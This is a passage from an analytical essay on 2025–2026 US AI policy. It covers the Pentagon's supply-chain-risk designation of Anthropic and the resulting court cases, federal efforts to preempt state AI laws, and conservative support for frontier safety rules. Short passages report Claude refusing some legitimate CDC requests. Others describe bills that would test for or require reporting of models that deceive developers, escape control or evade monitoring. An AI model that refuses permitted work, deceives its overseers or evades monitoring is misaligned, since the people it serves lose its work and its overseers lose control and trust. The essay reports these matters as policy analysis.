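Sacks's accusation can be read more charitably. A moratorium would have blocked Colorado's law as well as California's, so Anthropic helped preserve fairness rules by opposing it, whether or not the company cared about them. Someone who thought Colorado's law would corrupt AI models could reasonably hold this against Anthropic. But it would show only a side effect of the company's lobbying, not the plan that Sacks had alleged.

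His critics also pointed to former Biden officials on Anthropic's staff. Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, was the company's head of national security by December 2025, according to his Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). Anthropic had also hired from the Trump administration, and Chhabra's testimony was about competition with China, which has no obvious connection to diversity or discrimination. Hiring former officials can give a company contacts in their party and perhaps that party's outlook, but it is weak evidence of what the company wants from a bill unless someone can connect those officials to the bill's contents.

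The charge that Anthropic is Trump's foe has better evidence behind it, most of it about Amodei. He had publicly supported Kamala Harris for president, and Axios noted his absence from White House technology events. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (Crouse, 2025) described the same public distance in September, three weeks before Clark's essay. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and a prominent Democratic donor, then defended the company, which probably did not help Amodei look neutral.

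Anthropic's dealings with the government have been more cooperative than the label of foe suggests. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, the company welcomed the plan's support for data centers, federal use of AI and safety testing, and said that many of the recommendations matched its own earlier advice, but it asked for tighter export controls and for transparency standards. Anthropic was therefore an open critic on a few subjects and a supplier and ally on others.

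The earlier conservative complaints about bias had concerned ChatGPT and Gemini. Amodei cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Claude less politically biased than most of its main competitors. He had an incentive to choose a favorable study, and Claude could still be biased even if the study was right. But the accusation that it was biased also required evidence, and the administration did not act as if it had any. In August 2025, a month after Trump's order against "woke AI", the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, agreed to supply Claude to all three branches.

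Both sides in October had interests that their opponents pointed out, though these interests do not show who was right about state law. Axios noted that Sacks and other White House advisers came from wealthy technology circles, and that Anthropic was raising billions of dollars to build technology it said people should fear.

### The limits in the Pentagon contract

The second dispute began at about the same time as the first, but out of public view. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for its other customers. The military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the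 analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding each time.

That fall the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

Amodei gave a different reason for each limit. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". It is ordinary for a supplier to warn a customer about an unreliable product. The surveillance limit is more contentious, because Anthropic would refuse even if Claude could do the task well and legally. The company would then be substituting its judgment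 for that of Congress, even if many Americans preferred Anthropic's.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. The order appeared in a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He met Amodei on February 24. According to a declaration from Anthropic that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave the company three days to accept the language. If it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats seem inconsistent, since they imply that Claude was both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without.

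Amodei announced on February 26 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to replace it. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "corporate virtue-signaling" cloaked in the rhetoric of "effective altruism". He announced the supply-chain designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense.

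The General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management cut off Claude that day, and the Treasury and the State Department followed within a week. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. As of October, Anthropic was the only American company to have received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

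### The government's case

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, gave the official reasons in a memo dated March 2, three days after the posts. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. The Pentagon, he said, would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, sought an "approval role" in operations and criticized the department in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an actual operation.

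Some of these concerns had a basis. A commander needs equipment that works when ordered, and a model's developer influences which requests it refuses. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude and found that it rejected some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and nobody at the agency alleged bad faith. Michael also testified that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If his account is accurate, Hegseth's claim of a "veto" was exaggerated but had some basis.

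The sabotage claim fared much worse. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model after delivering it. It can enforce its two limits only through the contract. Government lawyers eventually dropped the backdoor argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a future model before delivery, and that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company not to do so.

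Even Michael's conduct was hard to reconcile with his memo. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, he emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had acted under two procurement laws, which put the dispute before two courts. Anthropic sued in both on March 9.

| | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit in Washington |
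|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Designation under a law based on a 2010 provision, Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | March 26: Lin blocked the measures for the time being | April 8: three judges refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
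| Latest position | Ruling in effect, with an appeal of the March order still open in October | Request for a rehearing pending in late November |

In their April order, the Washington judges weighed harms without deciding who was right. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. "Relatively contained" was probably fair, since a $5 billion loss would have been about 8% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was $65 billion by August. The judges agreed to hear the case quickly.

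In August, Lin ruled on the merits that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had given the company no chance to respond first. A company claiming retaliation must show that its protected speech was a substantial motive for the punishment, and Lin relied heavily on the two posts as evidence of that motive. She quoted "WOKE COMPANY", "virtue-signaling" and Hegseth's complaint about "arrogance", and concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic.

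She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps and that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier. Anthropic had never disputed the Pentagon's right to choose, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another company.

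A month later the Washington court upheld the designation under the 2018 law. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported their reasoning that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could together make the model unreliable in military operations. They also rejected the free speech claim that Lin had accepted. At the May hearing both judges had dwelt on how unpredictable AI models are, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That worry applies equally to any model that replaces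 Claude, so the case against Anthropic in particular has to rest on its restrictions and on trust.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a risk that permits blacklisting. Her distinction seems right to a layperson, since a saboteur would not disclose the restrictions in the contract. In a related criticism, Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) faulted the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described different threats. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned of uncertainty for every government contractor. CCIA was not a neutral observer, since the trade association had filed briefs for Anthropic and has members who sell to the government.

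Neither case is over. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the Washington case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling blocks the broader bans. The final rulings may have little practical effect, because in September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

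### What "woke" meant each time

Sacks's phrase "Woke AI and other AI regulations" treated "woke AI" as a kind of regulation, which was consistent with his attacks on Colorado's law. But "woke AI" could also mean that Claude itself was biased, and Amodei had to answer that charge. Evidence against one charge did not rebut the other.

When Trump used "woke" in February, the word had neither meaning. No state law was at issue, Claude had not given a slanted answer about race or sex, and the two limits had nothing to do with discrimination. The limits were not a frontier safety rule either, because Anthropic had written them into its own contract as a supplier and no legislature had imposed them. As an objection to AI policy, "woke" means almost nothing here. Trump did have a real complaint in the same post, that a private company was trying to dictate how the military fights, but he could have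 made it against a company of any politics.

Hegseth came closer to combining the two labels, referring to both "virtue-signaling" and effective altruism in one sentence about Anthropic. Companies that promote diversity are often accused of virtue-signaling, and critics of frontier safety rules had been blaming the effective altruism movement since 2023. But Hegseth was explaining why Anthropic had refused his terms, and he did not mention any state or federal AI regulation.

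The October posts therefore come closer to combining two policy objections. Sacks wanted to preempt both kinds of state rule, so he had a policy reason to discuss them together, although Anthropic had endorsed only a frontier safety rule. In February, a familiar insult was extended to a disagreement about weapons and surveillance. Anthropic would not necessarily have satisfied both men by withdrawing its support for SB 53 or by signing Hegseth's contract.

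Amodei thought the disputes were connected. In an internal memo on February 27, which The Information later published, he told employees that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had held to its limits. He was in a position to know something about the negotiations, but he was writing to his staff in anger on the day of the ban. Michael's memo and the formal designation contain no sign that Anthropic's views on regulation mattered. Officials may already have disliked the company for those views and been quicker to punish it. But nothing in Lin's account of the record proves that, and she based her finding on what Anthropic had said about military use.

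The outside briefs filed in the Washington case are a further reason to doubt that February's attack united opponents of AI regulation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic's supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation. CCIA, which opposed SB 1047 in 2024, also supported Anthropic. The docket lists one brief for the Pentagon, from a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute.

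## The federal campaign against state AI laws

Trump's and Hegseth's posts targeted one company, Anthropic, but a federal ban on state AI laws would block fairness rules and frontier safety rules across the country, whatever its supporters called them. Republicans in Congress tried to pass such a ban in the summer of 2025 and again at the end of the year. After the second attempt failed, Trump signed an executive order that condemned Colorado's fairness law by name. An earlier draft of the order had also condemned California's frontier safety law.

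### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed the first ban on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred states and localities from enforcing, for ten years, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025). SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, regulates AI models. The bill defined an automated decision system as any computational process that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". That definition covers the hiring and lending tools in Colorado's law. It also included ordinary statistical modeling, so a state could not have avoided the ban by regulating only simple software.

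The moratorium would have blocked over 1,000 bills that state legislators were considering, along with laws that Utah, Illinois, New York, Colorado and California had already passed, according to Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025). It exempted generally applicable laws, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) noted. So a rejected job applicant could probably still have sued under ordinary discrimination law, but the state could not have required the employer to test its hiring tool before using it.

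In committee, Republicans defended the moratorium on practical grounds. Jay Obernolte of California said that entrepreneurs would struggle with 50 different legal regimes, and Laurel Lee of Florida said that big companies could cope with a patchwork of state laws but small ones could not. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, called the moratorium a "giveaway to big tech".

Senators can remove provisions from a budget bill if they have too little to do with the budget, and the Senate version made the ban a condition of federal funding. Accounts differ on how much funding states could have lost. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that states regulating AI would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, said the text still put $42 billion in broadband grants at risk, according to the Senate Commerce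 Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. A state might give up its share of the smaller fund to keep its AI laws, but a threat to its broadband grants would have made the condition close to a ban.

According to Cantwell's release, the opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led the Republican governors. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republican senators thought their states already had valuable AI laws and worried about losing internet grants.

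Ted Cruz, who championed the moratorium, agreed on a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws, including those on child safety and Tennessee's law against copying a musician's voice with AI. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted their amendment 99–1 on July 1, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it.

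The vote made opposition to the moratorium look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted with the majority once the deal had collapsed, and the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the measure, said that hours earlier it had looked likely to survive.

It is also weak evidence of support for either kind of rule. Blackburn wanted to protect "kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*, and she praised state laws on children and entertainers. A Republican who voted with her for those reasons could still have opposed both Colorado's law and a frontier safety rule. The compromise would have suited such a senator well, because it spared the laws Blackburn had defended and did not name either kind of rule among its exemptions.

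Cruz nonetheless blamed the defeat partly on "radical left-wing groups" that, he said, hoped to "mandate woke AI" through the laws of Democratic states. He also listed China, Newsom and a teachers' union leader as opponents. Brown and O'Brien (2025) pointed out in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed him. His complaint about "woke AI" was about fairness rules, but the measure would have blocked nearly every kind of state AI law.

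### The November draft and the signed order

In a Truth Social post on November 18, 2025, Trump asked Congress to try again. He complained that some states were putting DEI ideology into AI models, "producing 'Woke AI'", and demanded one federal standard instead of a "patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". The New American's *Trump Eyes National AI Rules Overriding State Authority* quoted the post but attacked the plan from the right, arguing that it violated the states' constitutional powers.

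The administration circulated a draft executive order the next day (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*). The draft, reproduced in *Rumored Trump EO*, criticized California's frontier law and Colorado's fairness law in consecutive sentences. It blamed "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for "inciting these laws". Sacks had used almost the same words about Anthropic five weeks earlier.

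The drafters clearly merged fairness and safety rules, blaming the same people and the same motive for both. The charge was wrong about Colorado's law, because legislators there were worried about discrimination, not catastrophe. It had a little more basis in California, where Anthropic had endorsed SB 53.

The White House held back the draft order while Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* (2025). That attempt failed in early December, and Trump signed a revised order on December 11. The Federal Register published the signed text as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

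| | Draft of November 19 | Order signed December 11 |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier law | "Complex and burdensome", and based on a "purely speculative suspicion" | Not named |
| Colorado's fairness law | May force models to "embed DEI in their programming" and produce false results | May force models to produce false results; the only example of "ideological bias" |
| Who is to blame | Proponents of a "regulatory capture strategy" | Nobody |
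| Laws to challenge in court | State AI laws | State AI laws inconsistent with a "minimally burdensome" national policy |
| Laws that the proposal to Congress must spare | None | Lawful state rules on child safety, most data center matters and the state's own use of AI, with room to add others |

Trump complained in the signed order that 50 different state regimes make compliance harder, particularly for startups, that states increasingly require companies to "embed ideological bias within models", and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. He did not use the words "woke", "DEI" or "regulatory capture". Only the complaint about bias resembles any of these labels, and he applied it only to a fairness rule.

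The instructions to agencies changed much less than the complaints. Trump told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, including at least those that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and those that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The first category repeats the complaint about Colorado. The second could cover the reports that Colorado required, but it could equally cover SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish and report information. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, and a frontier safety rule is the most obvious candidate for such a conflict. Removing California's name therefore softened the complaints, but agencies could still target its law.

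California Governor Gavin Newsom's office listed laws on frontier models and catastrophic harm among those threatened by the order in *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025). The office had an interest in making the threat sound broad, but the order's clauses on disclosure support its reading.

When Bloomberg interviewed Sacks the day after the signing, he was unsure whether the administration would challenge California or New York, but he called Colorado's law "probably the most excessive", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. He also wrote on social media that the order "does not mean the Administration will challenge every State AI law", according to KVIA. His comments suggested that Colorado would be the first target.

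The exemption for child safety addressed a complaint that Republicans had made in July. The removal of the sentence about California is harder to explain. The administration may have doubted its legal case against SB 53, or it may have wanted to begin with a law that more Republicans disliked.

### What the agencies did

Trump's executive order told federal agencies to sue states, withhold money from them or propose rules. It did not itself cancel any state law, so states could keep enforcing their laws in the meantime. Bullock (2025) stressed in a legal commentary on the draft order that an executive order is not a statute. According to Crowell & Moring, courts are more reluctant to find a state law preempted by an agency's rules than by an act of Congress.

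The order told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The task force could in principle sue over fairness rules or frontier safety rules, for example by arguing that a state was unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* pointed out that a16z had published that argument in September. The Justice Department's best-known case is xAI's suit against Colorado, which the department joined on equal protection grounds. Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a November 29 review of the year's preemption efforts, lists no federal suit against a frontier safety rule. The White House did put political pressure on Utah Republicans over a frontier bill.

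The Commerce Department's list, which could cover both kinds of rule, was due on March 11, 2026, as was a notice making the listed states ineligible for some of the remaining broadband money. Broadband Breakfast does not report that either was published, but its article is short and could have left them out. The FCC has 90 days to open its proceeding on disclosure, which could threaten frontier rules, but that period begins only when Commerce publishes the list.

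The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted late in the campaign and targeted fairness rules. On July 1, 2026, it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about "truthful" outputs. The FTC reasoned that consumers expect an AI system to be accurate and objective, so a company that secretly steers the system toward some other goal may be violating the federal ban on deceptive business practices, even if it does so to obey a state law. The FTC (2026) concluded that a law like Colorado's, which "appears to coerce companies" into serving the state's ideological objectives, is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts" with federal regulation.

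The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concedes that a company may be able to avoid deception by being truthful about its model's aims. If so, a company could obey both state and federal law by following the state's rules and telling its customers. Colorado was also a poor example of a conflict by July, because it had already repealed the duty of care that critics said would distort outputs, and telling a rejected applicant that an employer used AI does not change what the AI produced. EPIC, a privacy group that had criticized Colorado's rewrite as too weak, told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law.

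A broad reading of "truthful outputs" could threaten some frontier safety rules too. For example, a state law requiring a model to withhold accurate instructions for making a dangerous virus would alter a truthful output. The FTC does not seem to want this result. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks raise no concern under the proposal. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) traced the contrast between accuracy and ideology to Trump's procurement order on "woke AI", which was about chatbots' answers, not catastrophic risk. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November 2026.

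The White House sent its recommendation to Congress on March 20, 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trump's instructions for the recommendation covered both AI fairness rules and frontier AI safety rules, since neither was among the listed exemptions. Congress has not enacted the recommendation.

State legislators kept passing AI laws in the meantime. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*, reported in June that they had retreated from broad bills, including ones that would hold developers accountable for bias, and were returning with narrower ones on subjects such as chatbots for children and preventing catastrophe. Levy attributed the retreat to governors who had vetoed or otherwise derailed the earlier bills as too onerous for the industry, and Polis had wanted to narrow Colorado's law since 2024. Trump's order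 may therefore not have caused the shift, although the outcome looks like the one it aimed at, with fairness rules in retreat and frontier safety rules still advancing.

### "Patchwork" and "burden"

Politicians who call state AI laws a "patchwork" are objecting to having many different laws, and those who call them a "burden" are objecting to the cost of obeying them. They can make either complaint about a bias assessment or a safety framework without denying that discrimination or catastrophe is a real problem, which helps them build a coalition. Someone who thinks "woke AI" is a silly phrase may still dislike having 50 sets of rules. Democrats have made the same complaint, and DLA Piper listed the governors of California and Colorado among those who had warned about a state-by-state approach.

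Many of these objections are probably sincere. State laws do differ, and 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*. Compliance also costs small companies more relative to their size. If a firm sells a hiring tool in ten states and pays $20,000 for legal advice on each state's law, it would spend $200,000. That is 10% of revenue for a firm that earns $2 million a year, but 0.02% for one that earns $1 billion. A person can also object to a patchwork of state laws without rejecting all regulation, as Polis did when he asked for federal preemption even as he signed Colorado's fairness rule.

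The hiring tool example supports the objection to fairness rules much better than the objection to frontier safety rules, because startups are exempt from SB 53's main duties.

A different version of the argument fits frontier rules better. In his testimony for the hearing "AI at a Crossroads," R Street analyst Adam Thierer warned that one or two large states could set policy for the whole country, because companies would have to follow the strictest law. An employer can use different hiring procedures in Denver and Dallas, but a developer that trains a single model for the whole country cannot easily give each state a different one. A strict California law on training or testing that model would therefore affect users in Texas too. SB 53's publishing and reporting duties are less of a problem, because a developer can meet them in California without changing the model.

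The industry also has a clear commercial interest in blocking state laws. OpenAI, Google and a16z spent months lobbying for federal action against them, according to Insurance Journal. The drafters of the November order accused supporters of state laws of regulatory capture, but Stigler's theory applies just as well to an industry that gets rules removed. As with Anthropic's support of SB 53, a commercial interest is a reason to check the industry's argument but doesn't prove it wrong.

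The replacement a critic would accept for state laws can show whether the critic objects only to the patchwork or also to regulation itself. A strict national law would end the patchwork as completely as a weak one, so someone who objects only to the patchwork should be willing to consider a strict one. The moratorium would have replaced state laws with nothing, and Trump's order asks for a "minimally burdensome" standard. Both positions make sense as opposition to regulation, but their supporters wanted less of it as well as more uniform rules.

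In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, federal law would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Obernolte, who had defended the moratorium but hoped it would not need to last ten years, is now sponsoring the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

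The FRONTIER Act treats the two kinds of rule in nearly the opposite way from Trump's order. It would displace much of the content of state frontier safety rules but keep generally applicable laws and rules for organizations that use AI, categories that cover most fairness rules. Duties on developers of hiring tools are less certain to survive, because a court might read "developer" broadly and treat a required bias disclosure as a form of risk transparency.

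On November 19 Trahan called for a further change, "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, so this version has better prospects there than the moratorium. Companies would still face different rules in different states, so anyone who sincerely objects to that patchwork has reason to oppose floor preemption, however light the federal duties turn out to be.

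## Republican supporters of frontier safety rules

Some Republicans also opposed Trump's campaign against state AI laws. In February 2026 the White House pressed Utah Republicans to drop a bill much like California's SB 53, and in May more than 60 of Trump's allies asked him for federal rules far stricter than California's. Republicans who dislike progressive bias in chatbots but want the government to test the most capable models are treating "woke AI" and catastrophic risk as separate subjects, which is the best evidence that fairness rules and frontier safety rules can keep separate partisan labels.

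### Conservative arguments for regulating advanced AI

Some of the arguments are religious. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes concern about AI among some evangelical Christians. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that favors caution, explained this concern as a belief about human dignity. In this view, God created people in his image, so nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who has covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, considers the attempt to build something greater than the human mind one of "the most blasphemous endeavors" possible. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that many religious Christians see AI as a kind of "false god".

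A psychology professor used the same phrase in September 2025 at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, where Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also spoke about AI and unemployment. The professor warned that AI far more intelligent than people might kill everyone, and that even if it did not, it would ruin education, work, marriage and religion. A frontier safety rule would not fully satisfy someone who shares this view and regards superintelligence as idolatry. That person would object even to a model that tests showed would not help a terrorist make a virus.

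Arguments about the family usually lead to narrower rules. Angela Paxton, a Republican Texas state senator and former school counselor, told Woolf that she wants the state to keep its light touch but not to "beta-test on our kids".

Amy Kremer, who helped organize the rally before the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, now campaigns for AI regulation, partly because she distrusts large technology companies. She argues that the billionaires who removed Trump from social media want the "unfettered ability" to develop dangerous AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). She sees past censorship of conservatives as a reason to regulate these companies.

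Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser signed the May 2026 letter to Trump. Bannon, an official in Trump's first administration, had by then been warning his audience about lost jobs for more than a year. According to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), the signers made a national security argument. They wrote that the most powerful systems can now or will soon be able to help design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. They compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation, and asked for mandatory testing and government approval before release.

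The letter's proposal is close to the licensing that Sam Altman proposed in 2023. Sacks's complaint about a "DMV for AI" therefore fits the letter much better than it fits SB 53, which requires no approval. The proposal could also help the companies the signers want to restrain, because the large companies that Bannon and Kremer distrust are the ones best able to get through an approval process. The signers could answer that no company, large or small, should release a dangerous model, but they would still have to accept that their rule might leave fewer companies in control of the industry.

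### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Hawley had proposed mandatory federal testing almost eight months before the letter. On September 29, 2025, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to create a testing program in the Energy Department. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order.

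Every developer of such a system would have to take part and, on request, hand over information that could include its code, training data and model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The department would offer classified tests of how likely a system is to escape control, deceive its developers, threaten infrastructure or become a weapon for an adversary. The testers would need skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers, and each developer would receive a report on the risks found in its system.

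A developer that did not comply could not release its system, even as a free download, and would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill stops short of licensing, because a developer would comply by participating and supplying information, and the department would get no explicit power to block a model that did badly in the tests. But within 360 days the department would have to recommend permanent federal oversight, including licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options as drastic as nationalization in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

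The charge of regulatory capture is stronger against this bill than against SB 53 because this bill does not exempt small companies. A year of minimum fines would total $365 million, less than 0.6% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $65 billion. A startup with $20 million in annual revenue would owe that amount after 20 days. As computing gets cheaper, more small firms will reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, which the department could not change without congressional approval.

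Large developers probably did not want a bill that would make them show federal testers their most valuable secrets. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, quotes him blaming "Big Tech companies" for risks that "continue to grow unchecked and underreported". The bill's lack of an exemption for smaller developers looks like an oversight by drafters who were thinking about large companies.

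The incidents the department would test for include "a significant erosion of civil liberties" but not discrimination. A future administration might interpret that phrase to cover discrimination, but the bill does not require anyone to examine hiring or lending tools for bias.

### Utah's House Bill 286

In January 2026 Doug Fiefia, a first-term Republican in the Utah House, introduced a bill modeled on SB 53. Another Republican, Michael McKell, was its Senate sponsor. A House committee endorsed a revised version by 8 votes to 0 on January 27 (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

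That version of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have applied its main duties only to developers that had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and had annual revenue of at least $500 million. These developers would have had to publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan had to cover catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers also had to describe how they judge whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards they apply, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect unreleased models from theft.

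A developer also needed a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. The plan covered the risk that the chatbot would injure a child or cause severe emotional distress through behavior that would count as intentional or reckless in a human.

Fiefia let developers choose their own safeguards. Utah could have fined a company for publishing strong safeguards and ignoring them, but not for choosing weak ones. The maximum fine was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

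The reporting duties were more demanding. A developer would have had 15 days to tell Utah's AI office that a model had deceived it to escape monitoring, if the deception happened outside any test meant to provoke it and showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the incident put lives in imminent danger, the developer would have had 24 hours to alert the police or another safety agency. Every three months, it would also have had to give the state a summary of the risks of its internal models. An employee who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger could have sued for double back pay.

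The bill did not address discrimination in hiring, lending or any other decision. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* still presented the bill's failure as a setback for people who wanted rules on how AI affects their jobs, health care and schools, so even sympathetic coverage can confuse frontier safety rules with fairness rules.

On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda", as Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026) reported. Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026) described the letter as one line long. The White House gave no legal argument and did not use the labels "woke", "doomer" or "regulatory capture".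 Officials also spoke with Fiefia several times without proposing any change that would satisfy them, according to an Axios source.

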